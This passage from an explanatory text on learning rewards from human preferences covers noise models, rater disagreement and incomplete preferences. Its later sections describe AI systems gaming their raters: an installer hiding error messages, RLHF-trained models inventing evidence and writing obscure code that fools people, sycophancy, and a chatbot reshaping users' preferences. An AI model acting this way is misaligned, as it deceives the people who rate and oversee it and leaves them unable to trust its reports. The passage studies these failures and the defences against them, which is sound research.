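With the original values, the teacher would choose the edge about once in 1.2 million answers if it were worth −5, and practically never if it were worth −100. The learner couldn't tell −5 from −100 with any realistic number of answers. With the smaller values, the learner can easily measure the gap between the wide lane and the edge, but the teacher chooses between the two lanes almost at random. Even after 48,000 answers about the lanes, the learner would have about a one in six chance of ranking them in the wrong order.

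The learner could instead measure a large gap in small steps by comparing the wide lane with a scratched door, a scratched door with a dented one, and so on down to the edge. With 55 steps of about 2 points each and 100 answers per step, it could estimate the gap of 109 with a standard error of about 2. This takes 5,500 answers, and the Bradley–Terry model has to hold at every step.

Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which that form is wrong. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain each pair of answers only once, so the rate of agreement can't be measured directly. A reward model can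 pool similar pairs, but the estimate then depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

### Asking about risks and prices

The learner can also ask about the risk directly. Would the teacher rather take the wide lane for certain, or the narrow lane with a 5% chance of going over the edge? The teacher should choose the wide lane if the edge is worth −100 and the narrow lane if it is worth −5. By varying the chance, the learner can look for the probability p at which the teacher has no preference:

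p = (10 − 9) / (10 − value of the edge)

This is 0.9% if the edge is worth −100 and 6.7% if it is worth −5. Choices between gambles therefore reveal the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, without the teacher having to state a number or make a mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern made this the standard way to define utility in the 1940s. Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles over trajectories determine every trajectory's return, up to a zero point and a unit that don't affect which policy is best.

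People often misjudge small probabilities, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the known departures from rational choice. A teacher who treated every small chance as three times its real size would make the edge seem worth −320 instead of −100. Whitfill and Slocum suggest gambles as a topic for future work, but they tested a different remedy, asking people for a price.

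Five labellers compared more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers and said how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. The price for one pair, in which the worse answer was just the error message "#NAME?", was almost 50 times the price for another, in which the better answer was only more formal and informative. The reward model learned to make the difference between two answers' scores match the price. Because each price is for the difference between two answers, it avoids the moving baseline that made people score the same step differently for good and bad dogs.

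Whitfill and Slocum first tested the prices on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could also say which model they preferred overall. A version of DPO trained on prices chose the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. When the two methods disagreed, the version trained on prices was right 92% of the time. This is good evidence that prices capture a person's own priorities, because the same labellers gave both the prices and the overall verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in large-scale training.

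In a full training run on the labellers' data, the version trained on prices and ordinary DPO both produced the preferred answer about 51% of the time. When the researchers weighted each case by its price, the version trained on prices scored 57% and DPO scored 53%. The price-trained version did worse on style, scoring 56% against DPO's 67%, which is a sensible trade if style matters less. It also beat GPT-4 more often on a standard benchmark, though it won only 5.9% of comparisons, against 3.8% for DPO. The labellers never paid any money, so their prices may not match what they would actually pay.

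### Which rewards fit the same answers

Skalse and colleagues ask which reward functions a learner could still not tell apart after unlimited answers. They assume that the teacher compares total rewards. One change that often escapes detection is *potential shaping*, which gives the agent a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the agent leaves:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

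Here Φ is any function of the state that equals 0 when the task ends. In the example where an agent starts 10 steps from a goal, suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance to the goal. A step towards the goal then earns 0 instead of −1, and a step away earns −2. The total reward for every complete walk from that start rises by 10, so both sets of rewards rank these walks in the same order. Comparisons of short clips can differ, because a step towards the goal and a step away earn the same under the original rewards but not under the new ones.

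| Unlimited answers about | What the learner still can't determine | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, with Bradley–Terry noise | rewards for steps that can't happen | yes |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach | yes |
| Clips or whole trajectories, without mistakes | at least the scale, and sometimes the relative sizes of gaps | not always, if chance affects outcomes |
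| Gambles over whole trajectories | shaping, scale, and rewards for steps the agent can't reach | yes |

The first row is less useful than it looks because it requires the learner to know how reliable the teacher is and the teacher to compare clips of different lengths. These must include comparisons of a single step with an empty clip, which show whether the step is worth more or less than nothing. Raters usually compare clips of equal length, which leaves the zero point undetermined.

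The last column also assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose the teacher's Q for the wide lane is 9. The lane might be worth 9 on every run, or it might be worth 10 on nine runs out of ten and 0 on the other, when a rockfall blocks it. If engineers secure the rocks, the lane is still worth 9 in the first case but 10 in the second, and the teacher's old Q doesn't show which case applies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on where a step leads, a reward inferred from Q values can be almost arbitrary wherever the chances of each outcome have changed. Comparisons of whole drives keep the runs with and without a rockfall separate, so they can contain information that the teacher's values lack.

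Real learners also get a limited number of answers, mostly about their own recent behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the effect with simulated answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new robot from scratch. With the total number of comparisons fixed, more practice between rounds of comparisons made the first robot run better but the new one run worse. They suspect that most of the comparisons then showed good running, and so gave the reward model little information about how to get from bad running to good.

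*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how much error such ambiguity can cause by considering every reward that fits the feedback. In its example, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a triangle at 0.2 and a square at 0.1. The learner has to estimate how much more she would like a policy of always steering right along a road with these objects than one of always steering left. The correct answer is 0.39. The learner has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The rewards that fit all six give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner can't be sure which policy Alice prefers.

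Their algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82. Most methods use any reward that fits, so they could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

The learner can use the same principle to choose an action, picking the one with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose the learner at the fork knows that the lanes are worth 10 and 9 and that the edge is worth between −100 and −5. Compared with the better choice, it can lose at most 0.25 by taking the wide lane and up to 4.5 by taking the narrow lane, so it takes the wide lane.

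But if the learner knows only the order and assumes, as Lazzati and Metelli do, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, it takes the narrow lane. That choice can now lose at most 0.05, because nothing is worth less than 0. The wide lane could lose 0.95, because it might be almost as bad as the edge. The learner therefore goes over the edge on one run in 20, and a worst-case rule can't protect it from this unless it has some idea of how bad the edge is.

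### When raters disagree

Developers usually pool answers from many raters and train one reward model on them. If 80% of the answers favour A over B, every rater may find the choice fairly close, or 80% of the raters may be certain of A and the other 20% certain of B. The reward model is trained on the same 80% split in both cases, so the rate of agreement no longer measures how strongly anyone feels.

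Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the high-income users make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, while the others each gain 50. The average gain is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, but 80% of the comparisons favor answers without the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average value from pooled comparisons, however many it has.

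A reward model trained on comparisons from different raters ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others, rather than by average worth to the raters. The two orders match if the raters' differences from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. The Borda order can be wrong when a minority cares much more about one option than about the rest. Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, for example by ranking the strongest rival to their favourite last.

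Majorities can also contradict themselves when every rater is consistent. Suppose the mountain road has a tunnel as a third way through, and three passengers rank the routes:

| Passenger | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | narrow | wide | tunnel |
| Ben | wide | tunnel | narrow |
| Cleo | tunnel | narrow | wide |

Ana and Cleo prefer narrow to wide, Ana and Ben prefer wide to tunnel, and Ben and Cleo prefer tunnel to narrow. Each route loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no favourite, as with the driver who weighed travel time against scenery. The votes would be the same if Ben were terrified of heights and the others hardly cared which way they went.

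*Nash learning from human feedback* handles cycles by finding a policy that no other policy beats on average, like the von Neumann winner described earlier. Here it would choose each route a third of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) measures how much welfare a method can lose by using only comparisons, and finds that Nash learning keeps this loss as low as any such method can. But Nash learning would still send Ben along the narrow lane on a third of the trips, because votes don't record his fear.

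Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting disagreement with a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The range widens when raters seem to judge the answer by different standards. They tried the model on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but did not give it labels showing which standard each rater had used. They then tested it on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Their best version did so for 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

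The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range. Judging answers by the average of the range instead made the new models do worse than the ordinary one. This caution works well when the hidden disagreement is about harm. It could make the college chatbot worse, because information that greatly helps a few students and annoys the rest may also have a wide range.

Asking labellers for prices doesn't settle how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's prices by how much they typically vary, which puts everyone on a common scale but also removes real differences in how much people care. Using the prices unadjusted would favour people with more money, and the students who need the Pell Grant could offer the least. Whitfill and Slocum mostly avoid the issue by assuming that the developer's preferences are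 the ones that count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't help, because it removes the separate reward model without deciding whose preferences matter.

### Reasons for a preference

Even with one rater and exact numbers, the learner doesn't know why one option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea of being better. Suppose a passenger prefers the wide lane to the narrow one. They may dislike heights, or enjoy the view from the wide lane. If the next fork offers a high bridge with a fine view or a low road through a forest, the first reason favors the road and the second favors the bridge. The learner could ask about every new fork, but it would need far fewer answers if it knew the reason.

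In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask raters for part of the reason behind each preference. A rater watches two attempts at a task, names the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and says which attempt is better on each. One reward model learns all the qualities and takes a quality's name as input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" as much the same. The robot learns which behaviour goes with which scores, and a user can then ask for high scores on the qualities they want.

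The experiments covered four real tasks, including folding shorts and setting a table, and two simulated ones. The method did 38 percentage points better than alternatives that used only overall preferences or a simple success signal. The robot could also combine behaviours that never occurred together in its data. In one simulation, the data showed the robot putting a nut on the left peg quickly or on the right peg slowly, and the goal was to put the nut on the right peg quickly.

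Comparing options on separate qualities doesn't show how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. At the fork, the narrow lane is faster and the wide lane is safer, but the learner can't tell from this whether the extra speed is worth a 5% risk. The user has to decide that when choosing the scores.

### Options that can't be ranked

Sometimes the rater can't make the trade-off either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet also not think they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people.

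Most preference data can't record such gaps, because raters have to pick one option. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this makes a fully rational person look like one who makes mistakes. The doctor who couldn't rank two cancer patients' outcomes would be an example. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the related example of a traveller who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. An AI system that sees only the choice can't tell whether the traveller preferred Lisbon or just had to go somewhere.

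Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" is an improvement, but the learner also needs a way to use that answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping a separate reward for each value, or scoring each option with a range instead of a single number. They would model a person as first judging the options by each value separately, then weighing the values against each other where possible, and finally deciding. A learner with such a model could recognise a hard choice and leave it to the person.

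*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) develops part of the mathematics for comparisons with four possible answers instead of two. It shows what the answers can determine about the rewards and how many answers the learner needs. It also proves that any suitable model of such answers makes training harder, because the learner can get stuck on rewards that fit better than all similar ones when a better fit exists elsewhere.

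Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would go further and train AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of anyone's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that such standards can be incommensurable too. For example, a good assistant is honest and kind, but these standards may not settle whether to give a grieving user a painful answer or a comforting but incomplete one.

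## When the teacher judges without seeing or knowing enough

Raters often judge work they can only partly see, or whose faults they wouldn't recognise. Their preferences then show which option looks better to them, and a learner trained on those preferences may improve only how its work looks.

### The copied picture

Paul Christiano described the problem in 2016 with the example of an agent that has to draw an original picture but instead takes an existing one and changes a few details. The agent needs only one source, but a rater would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying, so even a rater much smarter than the agent may miss the copy.

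As a made-up example, suppose original work earns a reward of 10, an undetected copy earns 11 because it is better drawn, and a detected copy earns −100. The agent copies from a collection of a million pictures, and the rater has time to check 1,000 of them. The rater catches one copy in 1,000, so copying earns about 10.9 on average and training favours it. For original work to earn more, the rater would have to check more than 9,000 pictures every time. Asking the rater to compare two new pictures wouldn't help, because the comparison doesn't show where either came from.

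Christiano concludes that direct judgement works only if the teacher is better informed than the learner about what is good. In that case, the learner's best guess about what the teacher will approve of is also its best guess about what is good. It seems plausible that a teacher smarter than the learner would be better informed. But the teacher may have no access to the computation that produced an action, and that computation is itself evidence about the action.

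### Raters who see only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a rater who sees only part of what the learner did. The rater sees a record of each attempt, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater's choices between attempts follow the Bradley–Terry model, but with the returns expected under that belief in place of the actual returns. They prove that if the same events always produce the same record, a learner with unlimited comparisons ends up maximising the return the rater believes it achieved.

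The rater can be wrong in two directions. The overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater's estimate is too high, counting zero whenever it isn't, and the underestimation error is the average amount by which it is too low. For any policy,

believed return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater isn't the one that really is best. It has a higher believed return than the best policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation error must be larger or its underestimation error smaller. Lang and colleagues name the two distortions:

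- *Deceptive inflation*: the learner increases the overestimation error, and looks better to the rater than the best policy does.
- *Overjustification*: the learner reduces the underestimation error, but achieves a lower true return than the best policy.

Overjustification is the less obvious fault because it gives the rater more accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

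Their main example is an assistant that installs software. It has already installed some drivers, which is worth 1, and can now try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. If the log contains nothing about the second package, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failure.

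| What the assistant does next | True return | Return the rater believes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs the package, showing any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs the package, hiding any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The rater values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 if nothing failed and −5 if the log hides a failure. The rater correctly values an open failure at −4, so the learner hides its failures, which is called deceptive inflation. Hiding failures would improve the learner's rating unless the rater was more than 83% sure that a silent log concealed one.

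A more suspicious rater can cause the other distortion. Suppose that only 10% of attempts succeed and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is now the best policy, with a true return of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4 because it leaves a silent log. The learner therefore tries to install the package with errors showing, which is worth −2.5.

The theorem applies whether the learner is trained with DPO or with a separate reward model. It assumes the rater doesn't know the learner's policy. A rater who knew exactly how often this assistant hid failures, and understood the software perfectly, would judge policies correctly on average. Real raters are somewhere in between, because they may notice a pattern of silent logs.

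A developer who knows what raters believe can try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues simulated this in four versions of their examples. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck, and ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth version, the case in the table, the learner still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the rater's answers don't show how much each kind of success is worth. The simulations also gave the learner the rater's exact beliefs, which no developer would have.

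### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human raters. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs.

The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. One was trained to predict people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs, so a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for the problem. A pilot study had shown that people also relied on a few simple tests.

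Wen and colleagues then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the questions, 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, 10 students could run the code and had ten minutes to judge each one. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
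|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. After training, the raters in the first row did worse than a coin toss. The raters weren't putting in less effort, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

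The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. For one problem, its program passed all of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

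These figures probably overstate the effect in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) examined the code and found that neither question-answering reward model was given the passage during training, and the model being trained got only the beginning of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so training had little room to make the model more accurate but could still make it more persuasive.

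Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, a prompt to reason before answering, and the full passage available to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result. They didn't repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, where the shortening was less severe.

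Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the information raters had, because real raters don't have time to check long texts. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when the judge can't tell whether an answer is right, as in Christiano's picture example, but it is weak evidence about how often developers create that situation by accident. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products that learn from their users' ratings.

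### Flattery

A rater can also prefer a worse answer because it is pleasant, or because the rater shares its mistake. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences increases it.

They start from the formula behind DPO, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward, and then rescales. Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Then

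odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (the same average over correcting answers)

Suppose the model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers then score 1 point higher than correcting ones. After training with β = 1, the model will agree 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, which lets it move further from where it started, it will agree 65% of the time. A mild preference among raters can therefore make the model agree much more often. The increase is small if the model almost never agreed with the mistake before training.

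To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. This selection made agreement with users more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest.

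Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would cancel the effect exactly. They prove that the right penalty stops flattery from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it. The developer also has to know which of the users' beliefs are false, and the problem arises partly because raters don't know this.

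They suspect that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person is likely to believe the mistakes in the prompt. Users who rate their own conversations are in this position. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

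OpenAI soon explained more fully that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI initially thought that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model flatter users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

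This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it does show that a developer could weaken a reward that discouraged flattery by adding another based on users' ratings. OpenAI's pre-launch tests also included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences from a small group of users, and such tests can easily favour a flattering model.

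### Would actions or values do better?

Suppose rain has weakened the narrow lane at the fork, so that one car in 20 goes over the edge however well its driver steers. The lane is now worth 4.5 to any driver, as it was to the learner that fell off it on 5% of its runs. A teacher who doesn't know about the damage still takes the narrow lane, values it at 10 and prefers it to the wide one, so the teacher's actions, value function and preferences are all wrong for the same reason.

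One advantage of demonstrations is that a learner trained by behavioural cloning gains nothing by persuading anyone, because nobody rates what it produces. It can still copy a teacher's false beliefs or the flattery in its training text. It may also be unable to do what the teacher does, as with the robot that couldn't stack blocks quickly.

Other forms of imitation also need something to judge the agent's work. A discriminator that has to tell the agent's pictures from a human artist's has as much trouble spotting a copy as the rater did. Christiano adds that the developer can't help the discriminator by revealing how the agent worked, because that would show which pictures were the agent's. In inverse reinforcement learning, the inferred reward function has to judge the pictures and has the same difficulty.

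Measured outcomes can correct the teacher's mistakes. If AggreVaTe sent enough cars down the weakened lane, their average return would approach 4.5 whatever the teacher believed, though some cars would be lost. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often when they were wrong.

But few tasks have an outcome that a program can measure. Nobody can run a set of tests on advice about a career or a marriage, for example. Even when a program can measure the outcome, the measurement has to capture what matters. Wen and colleagues rewarded their programming model when its code passed two easy tests, and this training produced code that fooled people.

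### Helping the rater

One response is to show the rater how the learner produced its work. If a drawing program looked at a particular painting, the developer can show the rater that painting, so the rater has to compare the drawing with only one painting instead of a million. There may be no record of which painting the program used if it memorised the painting during training.

Researchers can try to recover hidden information with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that could almost perfectly detect bad code from a model trained to write it when given a secret cue. On their own model, the probe did little better than guessing. A probe that finds planted faults may therefore miss the ones that ordinary training produces.

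Christiano also considered training the learner to explain its work, for instance by pointing out similarities between its picture and existing ones. But an honest explanation can lower the score. In the made-up example, naming the source would change the reward from 11 to −100, so a learner that gets a single reward for the picture and explanation together would learn to leave the source out. A developer can avoid this conflict by rewarding a separate critic for finding faults, though someone still has to check that the faults are real. In 2022, OpenAI researchers led by Saunders found that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers haven't tested most other forms of assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

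In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Khan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with passages from the same collection that Wen and colleagues used. People who couldn't read the passage chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. A tool confirmed which quotations came from the passage, so the debaters couldn't invent evidence unnoticed. This is a good result for an uninformed judge, but many questions people ask a chatbot have no single text to check quotations against.

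These methods try to meet Christiano's condition by making the rater and the assistant together better informed than the learner. They may fail if the assistant misses the same things the learner misses, or has itself learned to please raters.

A developer could also pay for a thorough inspection of some of the work. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements from raters who see everything with many cheap ones from raters who don't. The right mixture depends on the penalties. With the figures in the table, a learner that maximised its average rating would gain by hiding failures unless the rater inspected more than two thirds of the silent logs. If a hidden failure subtracted 50 instead of 6, and the rater's view of uninspected logs stayed the same, inspecting about one in 20 would be enough.

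Sometimes a rater can learn what they need to know by waiting. For example, a user will find out that a package failed to install when they later run a program that needs it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it planned to revise how it uses feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. But waiting slows training, and a user who is satisfied after six months may not know which of several hundred answers helped.

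### When the learner changes the preference

People's preferences can also change while the developer waits. Suppose a passenger who is afraid of heights asks for the wide lane, but the car keeps taking the narrow one. After a month the passenger has got used to the drop and prefers the narrow lane. The passenger would rate the car badly on the first day but well on the last.

The passenger's final answer may be sincere and well informed, so better evidence about the drives wouldn't settle which rating to use. A learner that trains on later ratings can raise them by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want what it already provides. A chatbot could do the second by flattering a user until honest criticism feels rude. Using only the first day's answer would remove the reward for changing the passenger's mind, but it would also keep the car in the wide lane even if the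 passenger had got over the fear by taking up climbing.
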